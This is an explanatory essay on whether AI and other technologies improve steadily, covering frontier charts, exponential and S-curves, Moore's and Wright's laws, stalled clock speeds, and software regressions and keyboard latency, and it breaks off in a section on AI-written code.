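# Does AI progress follow a steady upward trend, and where does that expectation come from?

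## What does it mean to say that AI improves steadily?

Most people now use the term artificial intelligence (AI) to mean chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and the programs behind them. Their makers release new versions several times a year, and many users expect each version to be better than the last. An often repeated form of that expectation comes from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies innovation. One of the four rules in his book *Co-Intelligence* (2024), a guide to working with AI, is to assume that this is the worst AI you will ever use.

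The last rule is advice about planning. Mollick explained it on a 2024 podcast from Stanford Seed, an institute that supports entrepreneurs in emerging markets. He said start-ups were betting on fixes for the problems AI had that year, and asked why anyone would call that a bet on the future. Such advice can be sound even if its forecast sometimes fails, but people easily turn it into a plain forecast. The podcast's host, Darius Teter, restated the rule by saying that today's AI "will be nothing compared to what's coming in the future". The online magazine Big Think summarizes it as "AI is only going to get better". The book's own sentence, as the writer Derek Sivers copied it into his reading notes, doesn't include the word "assume": whatever AI you are using now "is going to be the worst AI you will ever use".

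The rest of the book is more cautious. It closes with four possible futures, which *Book Review (mini): Co-Intelligence by Ethan Mollick* lists as no growth, slow growth, exponential growth and a "machine god" that ends human dominance. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's journal, Mollick thinks a standstill is unlikely and expects either linear or exponential growth.

Critics mostly object to the slogan "this is the worst it will ever be." Chris Thomson's *Questioning the inevitability of better tech* (2025), written for Jisc, a British body that supports technology in education, argues that people who use the slogan treat improvement as inevitable, and so excuse present faults by pointing to future fixes. Thomson gives web search as an example of a technology that got worse. *Chatbots may not get better. Look at how search engines got worse* (2025), an essay in the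 British magazine Prospect, makes the same comparison and names Mollick.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the slogan means, and people who repeat it run together at least four claims:

1. The frontier, meaning the best score that any model has reached up to a given date, rises.
2. The frontier rises at a constant rate.
3. Each new model beats the one before it on everything.
4. Each user gets better service as time goes on.

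One of these claims can be true while another is false. The frontier can rise unevenly, while half of all new models disappoint, or while a particular person gets worse service than a year ago. Most charts of AI progress are about the frontier. The slogan's use of "you" and "use" makes it closest to the claim about users, which the charts support least.

### Some terms

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Developers first pretrain the model by running a huge amount of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. On The Art of Manliness' *Podcast #1,065*, Mollick listed Wikipedia, much of the web and every public-domain book among the early training text. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour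 more likely. In one variety, the scores come from people who compare answers and pick the one they prefer.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model. Mollick (2024), in *Scaling*, distinguishes it from the computing power a finished model uses when "thinking" about a question, which can also improve the answer.

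A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GPQA, for example, consists of science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. According to Mollick, doctoral students with access to Google answered about 31% correctly outside their own field and about 82% within it, while AI models' scores rose from around 35% in the summer of 2024 to around 85% the following spring. A capability curve plots such scores against the models' release dates.

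### Why a frontier line never falls

Suppose that a company releases five models in turn and tests each on the same benchmark.

| Release | Score | Frontier (best so far) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 62 | 62 |
| 3 | 58 | 62 |
| 4 | 70 | 70 |
| 5 | 66 | 70 |

The scores fall twice. The frontier does not fall at all, and it could not have done. Each new value of the frontier, F, is the larger of two numbers, the old value and the new score s:

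Fₙ = max(Fₙ₋₁, sₙ) ≥ Fₙ₋₁

A sixth model that scored zero would leave the line flat at 70. A frontier chart plots the highest score so far, so it can never go down, whatever happens in AI.

Improvement is monotonic when no later version scores worse than an earlier one on the chosen measure. The five scores are not monotonic, although the frontier is by construction. The scores do trend upward. A trend is the average direction and rate of change of a series over time, so single points can fall below it. A straight line fitted to the scores rises 4 points per release, while one fitted to the frontier column rises 4.8. The frontier chart in this example therefore makes progress look somewhat faster than it was, and it also hides the two poor releases.

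A long flat stretch on a test where higher scores are still possible would therefore count against a rising frontier. Luck could also explain some of the rise. If there were no progress and each release were a random draw from the same unchanging pool, the nth release would set a record with probability 1/n. Twenty releases would then yield 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6 records on average, counting the first. Mollick (2026), in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, counts twenty different models that have held the lead since GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Without progress, it would take hundreds of millions of releases to average that many records. The number of new leaders is therefore very strong evidence that the frontier rises, and better evidence than the fact that the line has never dropped.

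The same essay also describes a stall from early 2023 to early 2024, when GPT-4 remained the best model in the world. Someone who concluded after ten months that frontier progress had stopped would have been wrong. Since then, a new model has taken the lead every six or seven weeks on average, so a year without a new leader would be much stronger evidence of a lasting stall now than it was then.

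### What a constant rate would look like

Growth is linear when a quantity gains the same amount in every period, and exponential when it grows by the same factor in every period. A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, which is called its doubling time. For example, Mollick uses figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, here 50%. Mollick starts from four minutes and counts eight doublings, which gives 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours, by April 2026. The eighth doubling added 512 minutes, slightly more than the 508 added by the first seven combined.

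Mollick writes in *The Twilight of the Chatbots* (2026) that people feel a steady doubling as a series of shocks because, on an exponential, each change over a fixed window is larger than the one before. This is true of exponentials, but also of some other series. In the series 1, 4, 9, 16, the steps also get larger, but the ratio of each term to the one before falls from 4 to less than 2, so the growth is not exponential.

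An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises faster and faster at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Its inflection point is where growth starts to slow. Well before that point, the curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, which makes forecasting hard.

Charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic vertical axis. On an ordinary axis equal distances stand for equal amounts, and on a logarithmic one they stand for equal ratios, so that the step from 4 minutes to 8 is as tall as the step from 512 to 1,024. An exponential grows by the same ratio in every period, climbs the same height in every period, and so comes out as a straight line. In symbols, if the time horizon is H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), with doubling time d, then

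log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d

which is a straight line of slope 1/d. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper, and an S-curve bends over towards the horizontal. Linear growth bends over too, even though the quantity is still gaining as much each year as it ever did. "Steady" means little until one knows which axis the speaker has in mind.

A trend break, meaning a date after which the series rises or falls at a clearly different rate, would refute the claim of a constant rate, whether progress sped up or slowed down. Mollick is not entirely consistent on this point. In October 2026 he called the gains on METR's measure "startlingly regular". Earlier that year, in *The Twilight of the Chatbots*, he had written that this measure and two others were rising at "a better than exponential rate", which would mean that the doubling time was getting shorter. In an interview with Sana Labs, a software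 company, he described a steady expansion most of the time and a "sudden leap" when reasoning models arrived. Big Think reports that he put the doubling time at five to nine months. That range is wide, because over three years a quantity grows 16-fold if it doubles every nine months and about 147-fold if it doubles every five.

Others have warned that progress might slow. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, warned of plateaus and even reversals. One possible cause was financial, since developers needed ever more expensive computing power to sustain even linear gains, and investors might lose patience. Prospect's essay of September 2025 reported a suggestion by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, that AI might be on an S-curve and near its flat part. Progress over the following months counted against that suggestion. By Mollick's account,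 models could do a couple of hours of work from a single prompt before the winter of 2025, and sixteen hours or more a few months later.

### Better at everything, and for everyone?

The claim that each new model beats its predecessor on everything is the easiest of the four to refute, because a single task on which the newer model is reliably worse disproves it. Developers have released models with such regressions. Mollick said something close to this claim on The Art of Manliness: as models get bigger, "they get smarter at everything". But his statement is about size, and a newer model may well be smaller and cheaper.

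Steady improvement also has to be reconciled with Mollick's best-known idea, the "jagged frontier", where "frontier" means the boundary between what AI can and cannot do, not a running best score. Mollick (2026) writes in *Co-Existence* that the boundary "keeps growing, but not evenly", and that some things people find easy, such as counting the objects in a picture, still lie outside it. Long-form writing stayed weak over the same thirty months in which mathematics went from terrible to superhuman. This unevenness is compatible with monotonic improvement, because only a decline in a skill would contradict it.

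The AI available to users does not always improve steadily. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company had to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all its customers because of an export control directive it received on 12 June 2026. Its other models stayed available. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026), subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July and would need usage credits after that.

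If someone had told a customer using Fable 5 on the morning of 12 June that it was the worst AI they would ever use, the next day would have proved the claim wrong. The interruption did not move the frontier, because Fable 5's scores still stood. Mollick had mentioned the interruption himself, yet in October he wrote that the slogan had been "literally true at every moment since" the earlier book. That holds if the slogan is about the best model in existence, but it was false for Fable 5's users for nineteen days.

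Access can also vary in more ordinary ways. OpenAI's GPT-5 switched between models under a single name. Mollick, quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, complained that people who didn't pay to choose a model, or didn't know to choose one, sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes "one of the worst", and that the switch could happen mid-conversation.

The critics' comparison with web search has some force here. Prospect grants that the servers and algorithms behind Google and Bing have improved. Search still got worse, because marketers and spammers filled the web with pages designed to rank highly faster than the engineers could respond. Thomson relies on the writer Cory Doctorow's account of "enshittification", in which a platform's owners attract people with a good service, lock them in, and then extract as much value from them as possible. The platform may still be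 working as well as ever for its owners. Both arguments could be right even if no model lost ability and the best models improved every month.

But what happened to search engines is only a reason to check how chatbot users are faring, and some of the evidence is favourable. Mollick calculates that the AI usage needed to answer a GPQA question correctly used to cost 30 cents and now costs 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. He also counts 180 models that are better than GPT-4 was at its release. Many of them have public weights (the internal numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download them and still have them after the next suspension or price change. Nineteen can run on a modern smartphone.

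## Where does the technology industry's expectation of constant improvement come from?

People believed in continuing improvement long before the technology industry existed. J. B. Bury's history of the belief, *The Idea of Progress* (1920), defines it as the view that civilisation "has moved, is moving, and will move in a desirable direction". Bury considered the part about the future essential. Greek writers knew that people had worked their way up from a primitive life, but most Greek philosophers thought the world was decaying, and they didn't expect new inventions to keep transforming it. According to Bury, the obstacles to a belief in endless progress began to give way only in the sixteenth century. He thought that nobody could prove or disprove the belief. Science had advanced without a halt for three or four hundred years, but that is a short period to judge from, and researchers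 might still reach a point where they could advance no further, for instance because nobody could improve their instruments.

Bury also recounts an 1843 warning from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Some thinkers had looked for a regular pattern in history so that they could use it to predict the future. Mill replied that such a pattern is only an "empirical law", which may fail outside the period it came from, and that people need to know its causes before they can predict with it. Moore's law, the best-known pattern of this kind in technology, began as a line through a few data points, and Moore looked for the causes ten years later.

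### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, which made integrated circuits, chips that hold many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore considered how many components a chip should have to make each one as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and package over more of them. But it also makes a defect that ruins the chip more likely, so beyond a certain number the cost per component rises. In 1965 that number was about 50. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. He based the forecast on five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

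By 1975 Moore was at Intel, which he had co-founded, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) he took the trend apart. The number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959, or sixteen doublings in sixteen years. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines for about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverness in design, such as giving less of the surface to wiring and insulation:

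20 × 32 × 100 ≈ 65,000

Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer. But designers had nearly run out of wasted space, and he thought they could contribute at most another factor of four, so growth had to slow. The factors for larger chips and finer lines multiply to 640, which over sixteen years is one doubling every 1.7 years. Moore predicted a doubling roughly every two years by the end of the decade. He could predict that growth would slow because he knew what caused it, as Mill had asked.

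Ethan Mollick, who later advised people to assume that they were using the worst AI they would ever use, wrote a history of Moore's law as a doctoral student at MIT. Mollick (2006) concluded that Moore's law is really several laws, which replaced one another as the industry changed. Moore's 1975 forecast, for example, relied on a new type of memory chip that was about to reach the market. The chip failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and growth slowed almost at once. Moore predicted the new growth rate correctly but overestimated the number of components. Many histories credit David House, an Intel executive, with the popular version of the law, in which chip performance doubles every eighteen months, but none of the writers Mollick asked could trace its origin.

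| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components per chip, at the lowest cost per component | 12 months | 1,024-fold |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 24 months | 32-fold |
| Popular version | Chip performance | 18 months | about 100-fold |
| Mollick's measurement of memory chips, late 1970s to mid-1990s | Transistors per square millimetre | 26 months | about 25-fold |

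A law that allows anything from 25-fold to 1,000-fold growth in a decade is hard to refute. The early record also looked smoother than it was. Moore's 1975 graph shows no chips from 1965 to 1968. He was plotting only chips close to the limit of what factories could make, and he found none from those years, as he later explained. But Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in the journal *Science* in 1977 with a label that covered circuits in general. Mollick thinks Noyce's articles did much to create the public belief in an unbroken rise.

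### How the forecast became a schedule

Moore told Mollick that he doubted anyone in 1975 was planning a business around his forecast. Within ten years chipmakers could hardly avoid doing so, which Mollick explains through the market for memory chips. The cost of a memory chip fell quickly as a company made more of them, so the first company to sell a new generation could cut its prices before its rivals arrived. While nearly all the makers were American, they could all run late together, which only delayed the whole generation. Then Japan's government and five Japanese electronics companies ran a joint research programme from 1976 to 1979. American firms delayed their next memory chip, the 64K, by trying out techniques meant for the generation after it. The Japanese firms improved their existing designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. A company could now lose customers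 by falling behind the forecast pace or by trying to jump ahead of it.

A chip factory needs etching machines, chemicals and test equipment from many companies, and none of them wants to spend years on a tool that the rest of the factory isn't ready for. In the early 1990s the American chipmakers' trade association began to publish roadmaps, which later became international. They set out, year by year, how fine the lines on a chip would have to be, what equipment this would take, and which problems were still unsolved. Suppliers could look up what their customers would want and when. These forecasts worked as deadlines, because a supplier that missed a date held up its customers or lost them to a competitor.

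Mollick lists the roadmaps among the forces that kept up the pace of chip progress after the mid-1980s, but he doesn't measure their effect. The roadmaps probably explain part of why progress was so regular. If so, steady progress in chips is weaker evidence for steady progress in fields where companies have no shared timetable.

### Why clock speeds stalled

A timetable can only help while the physics allows it. For decades smaller transistors were also faster, and buyers got used to processors whose clock speed, the number of cycles they run per second, kept climbing. Moore had noted in 1965 that a smaller circuit can run faster on the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out the rule with colleagues in 1974, and engineers now call it Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

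C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch), V the voltage and f the frequency. Suppose that engineers shrink all its dimensions, and the voltage, by a factor k. C falls to 1/k, V² falls to 1/k², and f can rise by k. Each transistor then uses 1/k² of the old power and takes up 1/k² of the old area, so a square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. With k = 1.4, a chip of the same size holds about twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, and runs no hotter.

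This stopped working around 2005. At very low voltages transistors leak current when they are switched off, so engineers could no longer lower the voltage with each generation. If V stays the same while everything else changes as before, the power per transistor doesn't fall, and with k = 1.4 the heat per square millimetre doubles every generation. To limit the heat, chipmakers stopped raising the clock speed. Intel's 486 processor ran at 25 megahertz in 1989, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, about 150 times as fast. Two decades later the fastest desktop chips reached about 6 gigahertz in short bursts.

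Transistor counts kept rising. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip, which speeds up only programs that can divide their work. Whether Moore's law held after 2005 therefore depends on which measure in the table is used. Storage also improved unevenly. According to the Computer History Museum's *2015*, the speed of hard disks improved much more slowly than their other measures, because a disk still has to spin and an arm has to move across it.

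### Wright's law

An older rule leaves out the calendar altogether. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes, proposed that the cost of a unit depends on how many units manufacturers have made so far:

unit cost = a × (cumulative output)^−b

Here a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how quickly the cost falls. If every doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^−b = 0.8 and b ≈ 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth $51.20. After ten doublings, the 1,024th unit costs about $10.74. The usual explanation for this decline is that people learn by doing.

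How fast the cost falls each year therefore depends on how quickly cumulative production grows. A factory that makes 1,000 units every year reaches a total of 2,000 after two years, 4,000 after four and 8,000 after eight, so each further 20% cut takes twice as long as the one before. But if the cumulative total doubles every three years, the cost falls by about 7% a year, a steady exponential trend like Moore's law.

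In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared Wright's law with Moore's law on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used a general form of Moore's law, in which unit cost falls exponentially with time. For each past year, they fitted each rule to only the earlier data, forecast later costs and measured the error. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was almost as accurate. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

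The two rules perform almost equally well because production of almost every technology in the database grew roughly exponentially. Time and cumulative output therefore rose together, and the data can't show which of them matters. If production stops growing exponentially, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to tell which prediction is right.

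They used their data to answer Bill Gates, who had said in 2010 that exponential improvement is rare and that people were "spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model". In their view, exponential improvement is common, and computing differs only in its speed. At the average rates Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimate in *How predictable is technological progress?*, the cost of a transistor halved about every 1.4 years, that of solar modules about every seven, and that of milk in the United States about every 35. Gates was wrong that exponential improvement is rare, but someone who expected other technologies to improve as fast as computers would be badly misled about almost all of them.

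### From chips to products and prophecy

General Motors made the annual model change routine in the 1920s, before chips existed. With computers, the new model often really was much better. Memory makers released a generation with four times the capacity every two to three years, and a large share of customers upgraded each time, as Mollick reports. Between generations, processor makers sold faster versions of the same design. Intel's 486 carried out 20 million instructions per second in 1989, and improved versions with the same number of transistors reached 27 million in 1990 and 41 million in 1991. People who bought computers in those years learned to expect a better one the next year.

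Version numbers also lead people to expect constant improvement, but they aren't evidence of it. Like the frontier on a chart, they can only go up, so version 8 follows version 7 even if it leaves users worse off.

Sellers also have a financial reason to encourage the habit. Suppose everyone who wants a computer already has one and replaces it every five years, so a fifth of owners buy a new one each year. If they replace it every three years instead, yearly sales rise by two-thirds without any new customers. When investors price a company's shares expecting sales to keep growing, its managers have good reason to want faster replacement. Some makers even shorten a product's useful life on purpose, a practice called planned obsolescence. The improvements may still be real, but a company whose investors expect growth will announce an advance every year, even when its engineers have little to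 offer.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, built a theory of history on the same pattern. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and earlier writing, he proposed a "law of accelerating returns", under which people use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress keeps speeding up. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, but argues that when one levels off another takes over, as electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits.

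The historical record supports this for computing. Nagy and colleagues cite research that found faster-than-exponential improvement in information technology over long periods. The assumption that a successor always arrives is weaker, and testing it requires looking outside computing.

### Technologies that stopped improving

The databases behind these laws contain too many successes to show how many technologies improve. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, among them crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. This was reasonable because they wanted to study technologies that improve, and some of the 13 may have improved too slowly for it to show up in a short series. But the original 66 were not a fair sample either. They were mostly technologies with published figures, and a product that fails early seldom leaves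 a long series of prices. The research is still good evidence that technologies that improve tend to do so exponentially.

The costs of three ways to generate electricity have changed very differently. Farmer and Lafond report that the inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

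Other prices fell for a long time and then rose. Nails are a good example because they have barely changed since the 1600s, so their prices need little correction for quality. In *The Price of Nails since 1695*, Daniel Sichel (2021) found that their price fell by a factor of about ten relative to consumer prices between the late 1700s and the middle of the twentieth century. Someone extrapolating that trend in 1930 would have had well over a century of data to support it. A blacksmith needed about a minute to forge one nail. Later, machines cut nails from strips of iron and then from steel wire, and today one worker minding seven machines can make about 3,500 a minute. Most of the price fall came from more productive ways of organising the work, though cheaper iron and steel also contributed.

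After that the real price rose, as steel became more expensive and productivity stopped improving. But some of the rise may reflect a change in what American factories made. From the 1950s foreign makers took over much of the market for basic nails, and American firms moved to specialised, more expensive ones, so the price series no longer followed the same product. The total cost of buying and driving a nail has also risen much less than the price of the nail itself, because nail guns make driving cheaper. In Sichel's example, that total, including wages, is 7.7 cents with a hammer and 3.6 cents with a gun.

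The official airspeed record is a closer test of Kurzweil's argument, because aviation has replaced its engines several times. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the record as three or four generations of technology, each of which improved until it reached its limits. Propeller aircraft with piston engines went from 41 km/h in 1906 to 755 km/h in 1939. They were then close to their limit, since the fastest one in level flight today, a heavily modified wartime fighter, has reached 855 km/h. Jets raised the record to 976 km/h in 1945 and 3,332 km/h in 1965. In July 1976 an American spy plane, the SR-71 Blackbird, reached 3,530 km/h, and no crewed jet has officially beaten it since.

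Over those seventy years the record doubled about every eleven years. If it had kept doubling at that rate, it would now be roughly 85,000 km/h, about twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons for the halt: the last type of engine had reached its limit, and nobody had enough economic or regulatory motive to develop a better one. The second reason seems more important, because faster flight was possible. The X-15, a crewed rocket plane, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, and the X-43A, a small uncrewed aircraft with an air-breathing engine, flew at 10,870 km/h in 2004. But extreme speed was expensive, and few customers needed it. Satellites could take many of the photographs the SR-71 had taken. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound, but its airlines retired it in 2003 and nobody replaced it, so airline passengers now take longer to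 cross the Atlantic than Concorde's passengers did in 1976.

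## Does software get faster and more reliable with each version?

People notice faster chips only through software, which has improved much less regularly. Programs often require "version 4.6 or better" of some other program. In *Software development and the myth of progress* (2011), John D. Cook, a mathematician who writes about programming, points out that this wording treats later versions as better by every criterion. By that standard, a new version would have more features and fewer bugs, be easier to use and more secure, run faster, use less memory, and cost less. If a release had an independent 90% chance of not getting worse on each of these seven criteria, the chance of it getting worse on none of them would be only 48% (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Real releases probably do worse, because new features use memory and introduce bugs.

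### Wirth's law

The best-known complaint about software speed is Wirth's law, which says that "software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster". Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, quoted it in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), but he credited it to someone named Reiser, offered it partly as a joke, and wrote that such laws are too general to prove or refute.

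A more precise version is possible to test. The time a task takes is

time = work ÷ speed

By Wirth's figures, Intel's processors became 335 times more powerful between 1978 and 1993. A task would take longer in 1993 only if the program did more than 335 times as much work, and Wirth doesn't show that it did. His main evidence is that text editors had grown about 100-fold in 25 years, from 8,000 bytes. But a program can grow 100-fold without doing 100 times as much work for each keystroke, because most of the added code doesn't run most of the time. His figures support the weaker claim that programs used up much of what the hardware had gained.

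Wirth mostly blamed time pressure, because simplifying a program takes long thought that companies rarely reward, while adding code is quick. He and Jürg Gutknecht built a system called Oberon between 1986 and 1989 to prove that software could be smaller. Its core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes, but the basic system lacked the pictures and icons that many buyers wanted.

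### Forty years of keyboard delay

One way to test Wirth's law is to time the same simple task on old and new machines. Dan Luu, an engineer, did this in 2017 because his computers felt slower than the ones he had used as a child. He filmed 13 computers with high-speed cameras and measured the time from the moment a key began to move until the screen finished showing the character. He typed into each system's standard text window, kept close to the default settings, and rounded to the nearest 10 milliseconds (ms). The Mac Observer reprinted the results for 21 combinations of computer, operating system and screen, including these:

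| Computer | Year | Set-up | Delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore PET 4016 | 1977 | Standard | 60 |
| Apple IIe | 1983 | Standard | 30 |
| Symbolics 3620 | 1986 | Standard | 300 |
| iMac G4 | 2002 | Mac OS 9 | 70 |
| iMac G4 | 2002 | Mac OS X | 120 |
| Custom-built PC | 2014 | Screen at 165 Hz | 50 |
| Custom-built PC | 2014 | Screen at 24 Hz | 140 |
| PowerSpec G405 | 2017 | Linux, screen at 60 Hz | 90 |
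| PowerSpec G405 | 2017 | Linux, screen at 30 Hz | 170 |
| PowerSpec G405 | 2017 | Windows, screen at 30 Hz | 200 |

The Mac Observer contrasted the Apple IIe's 30 ms delay with the 200 ms delay of the PowerSpec, whose clock runs 4,200 times as fast. That comparison exaggerates the effect of software. When Luu added a cheap video card that let the PowerSpec's screen refresh 60 times a second instead of 30, the delay under Linux fell from 170 ms to 90 ms. The two iMac results are a better test because only the operating system differs, and the newer system added 50 ms.

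Across the full list, the seven computers from before 2000 have a median delay of 60 ms, and the twelve set-ups from 2014 to 2017 have a median of 100 ms. The averages are almost equal, 104 and 110 ms, because two workstations from the 1980s were very slow. So Wirth's law holds for only some pairs of machines.

A faster processor helps so little because most of the delay is waiting. The operating system passes the keypress from one program to another, prepares images in advance and holds them in a queue, and the screen shows a new one only at fixed intervals. Luu's four results for the custom-built PC fit a simple formula:

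delay ≈ 36 ms + 2.5 × (time between screen refreshes)

At 60 Hz the screen refreshes every 16.7 ms, so the formula gives 78 ms, close to the 80 ms Luu measured. The formula includes two and a half refresh intervals. Half an interval is the average wait for the next refresh, and the other two are probably time in the queue. The Apple IIe had no queue, and a short program wrote the character directly into the screen's memory.

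Luu tested whatever machines he came across, and his results are nine years old. It is also unclear how much such delays matter. The research lab Ink & Switch puts the shortest delay people notice when tapping a touchscreen at about 70 ms, but knows of no study that has measured it for typing. Musicians do notice delays, and for years they could drum with their fingers on iPhone apps but not on Android ones, where extra delays of around a tenth of a second came at random moments. For most other work, how much a computer can process per second matters more, and Luu grants in *Keyboard latency* that modern machines can process much more.

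### Why programs decay

A program is a list of instructions, and instructions don't wear out. David Parnas, a software engineer, accepts this in *Software Aging* (1994) but argues that programs still get worse with age, partly because the world changes while they stay the same. A program he wrote in 1960 would still do its job perfectly if he could find the right computer, but nobody would want to use it. Most programs now also rely on code that other people maintain, such as operating systems, shared libraries and online services. If the maintainers of a library remove a function, every program that calls it can fail, even if nobody has changed those programs for years. Leaving a program alone is also unsafe because attackers keep finding holes in old code.

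Its owners therefore have to change it, and Parnas thinks that changes also do damage. People who don't understand the original design add code that conflicts with it, and after enough such changes nobody understands the program. It may grow 10-fold or 100-fold over several years and respond more slowly. Parnas also reports that, even in the industry's early years, observers documented systems in which each corrected error introduced more than one new error on average. If each fix introduces r new errors, clearing 100 errors takes

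100 ÷ (1 − r)

fixes, which is 125 if r is 0.2 and 1,000 if r is 0.9. Once r reaches 1, the work never ends, and the owners do better to stop fixing bugs or abandon the program.

Manny Lehman had described the same dilemma earlier in his laws of software evolution. Under these laws, a program that does a job in the real world becomes less useful unless people keep changing it, and the changes make it more complicated unless somebody works to simplify it. In Lehman's 1996 wording, as given in *laws of software evolution*, such programs "will be perceived as of declining quality unless rigorously maintained", so good maintenance can prevent the decline.

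The evidence for these laws is limited. Derek Jones, who blogs about software engineering data, notes that Lehman's original measurements came from a single IBM operating system, and thinks the dataset would attract little interest today. *On the evolution of Lehman's Laws* (Godfrey and German, 2013) argues that the way people develop software has been changing radically since. When researchers tested the laws on 30 web applications, the programs kept changing and growing but didn't become more complex in the way Lehman predicted.

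### How a fix breaks something else

A regression is a loss of quality or function from one version to the next. Many regressions start in code that several parts of a program share. Suppose an accounting program uses one function to turn typed text into an amount of money. Version 1 deletes commas, which suits American customers. Then a German customer, who writes twelve and a half euros as "12,50", complains that the program reads it as 1,250 euros. A programmer changes the function to treat a comma as a decimal point, confirms that the customer's example works, and releases version 2, which reads an American customer's "1,250" as 1.25 dollars.

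| Typed text | Meaning | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12,50" (Germany) | 12.50 | 1250 (wrong) | 12.50 |
| "1,250" (United States) | 1250 | 1250 | 1.25 (wrong) |

The amounts on American invoices are now a thousand times too small. The programmer was working on a German complaint and had no reason to check them.

A regression test is a saved input together with the correct output, and a computer reruns all the saved tests after every change. If the team had saved the American example as a test when it wrote version 1, the test would have failed the first time it ran on the new code. The programmer would have realised that the function needs to know which country the text comes from. Many teams also add a test for each bug they fix, so that the bug can't come back unnoticed.

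Tests protect only the behaviour they check. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had AI agents rebuild ten standard Linux programs from their manuals, and found that changes to one feature often broke another. The agents usually noticed when a test covered the broken part. In grep, which searches text, an AI reviewer mistook a negative limit on the number of results for an error, although the manual defines it as "unlimited". An agent changed the code accordingly, and the next reviewer caught the mistake and reversed it. But in less, which displays text files, eleven options did nothing. Four rounds of review missed this, and 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option.

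Easier updates may have made regressions more common. When software came on floppy disks, a company that shipped a bad version had no easy way to replace it. Now it can send out a correction the same day, so it loses less if it tests too little.

### What newer software does better

For some problems, better software has made computers faster, the reverse of Wirth's law. The mathematician Martin Grötschel calculated that a large production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and about one minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms about 43,000.

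People who think software has improved can also point to everyday gains. Twenty years ago, someone who forgot to save a document could lose hours of work, while today's word processors save automatically and keep a copy online. Browsers now encrypt most web traffic. Apple used to charge $129 for a new version of Mac OS X and now gives its updates away. Online maps, video calls and film streaming have no real equivalent in 1980s software.

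Many programmers still prefer the text editors Emacs and Vim, which date from 1985 and 1991, and sceptics cite this as evidence that software doesn't keep getting much better. But even more programmers have switched to newer editors, and hardly anyone runs the original versions of Emacs and Vim, because volunteers have kept updating both for decades. Old programs can also stay in use because they are very good at a narrow job. Cook's example is sed, a text-processing tool from about 1973, which does some common tasks in fewer keystrokes than its more powerful successors.

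The two sides are partly talking about different users. Automatic saving helps almost everyone, while a few experts lose a shortcut or some speed that they relied on. Complaints are also a poor guide to whether updates help more than they hurt, because people tend to speak up only when an update makes things worse. The sceptics are right that new versions often leave some users worse off, but software can do far more than it used to.

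### Is AI-written code less reliable?

AI writes a growing share of software. Coding agents are AI systems that edit code, run tests and submit changes on their own. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites an estimate that about 29% of the projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had used them by February 2026.

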